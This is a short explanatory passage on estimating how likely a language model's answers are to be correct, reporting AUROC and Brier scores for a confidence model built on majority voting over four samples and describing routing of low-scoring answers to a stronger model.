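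The success rate on a few examples gives every answer the same forecast, so it doesn't distinguish the answers that are likely to be wrong. The models' confidence did somewhat, with AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.79. Labelled examples can correct the overall level of the forecasts, and other signals, such as confidence, can rank the individual answers.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents (2026)* tested a combination of this kind on 100 questions. A language model answered each question four times, and a program took the most common answer. A simple statistical model then estimated the chance that this answer was right from seven signals, such as the answers' length and how much they agreed. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.147, compared with a Brier score of 0.236 for always predicting the overall success rate of 62%.

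Of the 50 answers with the highest estimates, 47 were right, while only 15 of the other 50 were. A system could therefore accept the top 50 and send the other questions to a stronger model. The ranking was much less useful within the lower half, where 6 of the next 25 answers were right and 9 of the last 25 were. All these estimates came after the model had answered four times, so they could save only later computation.
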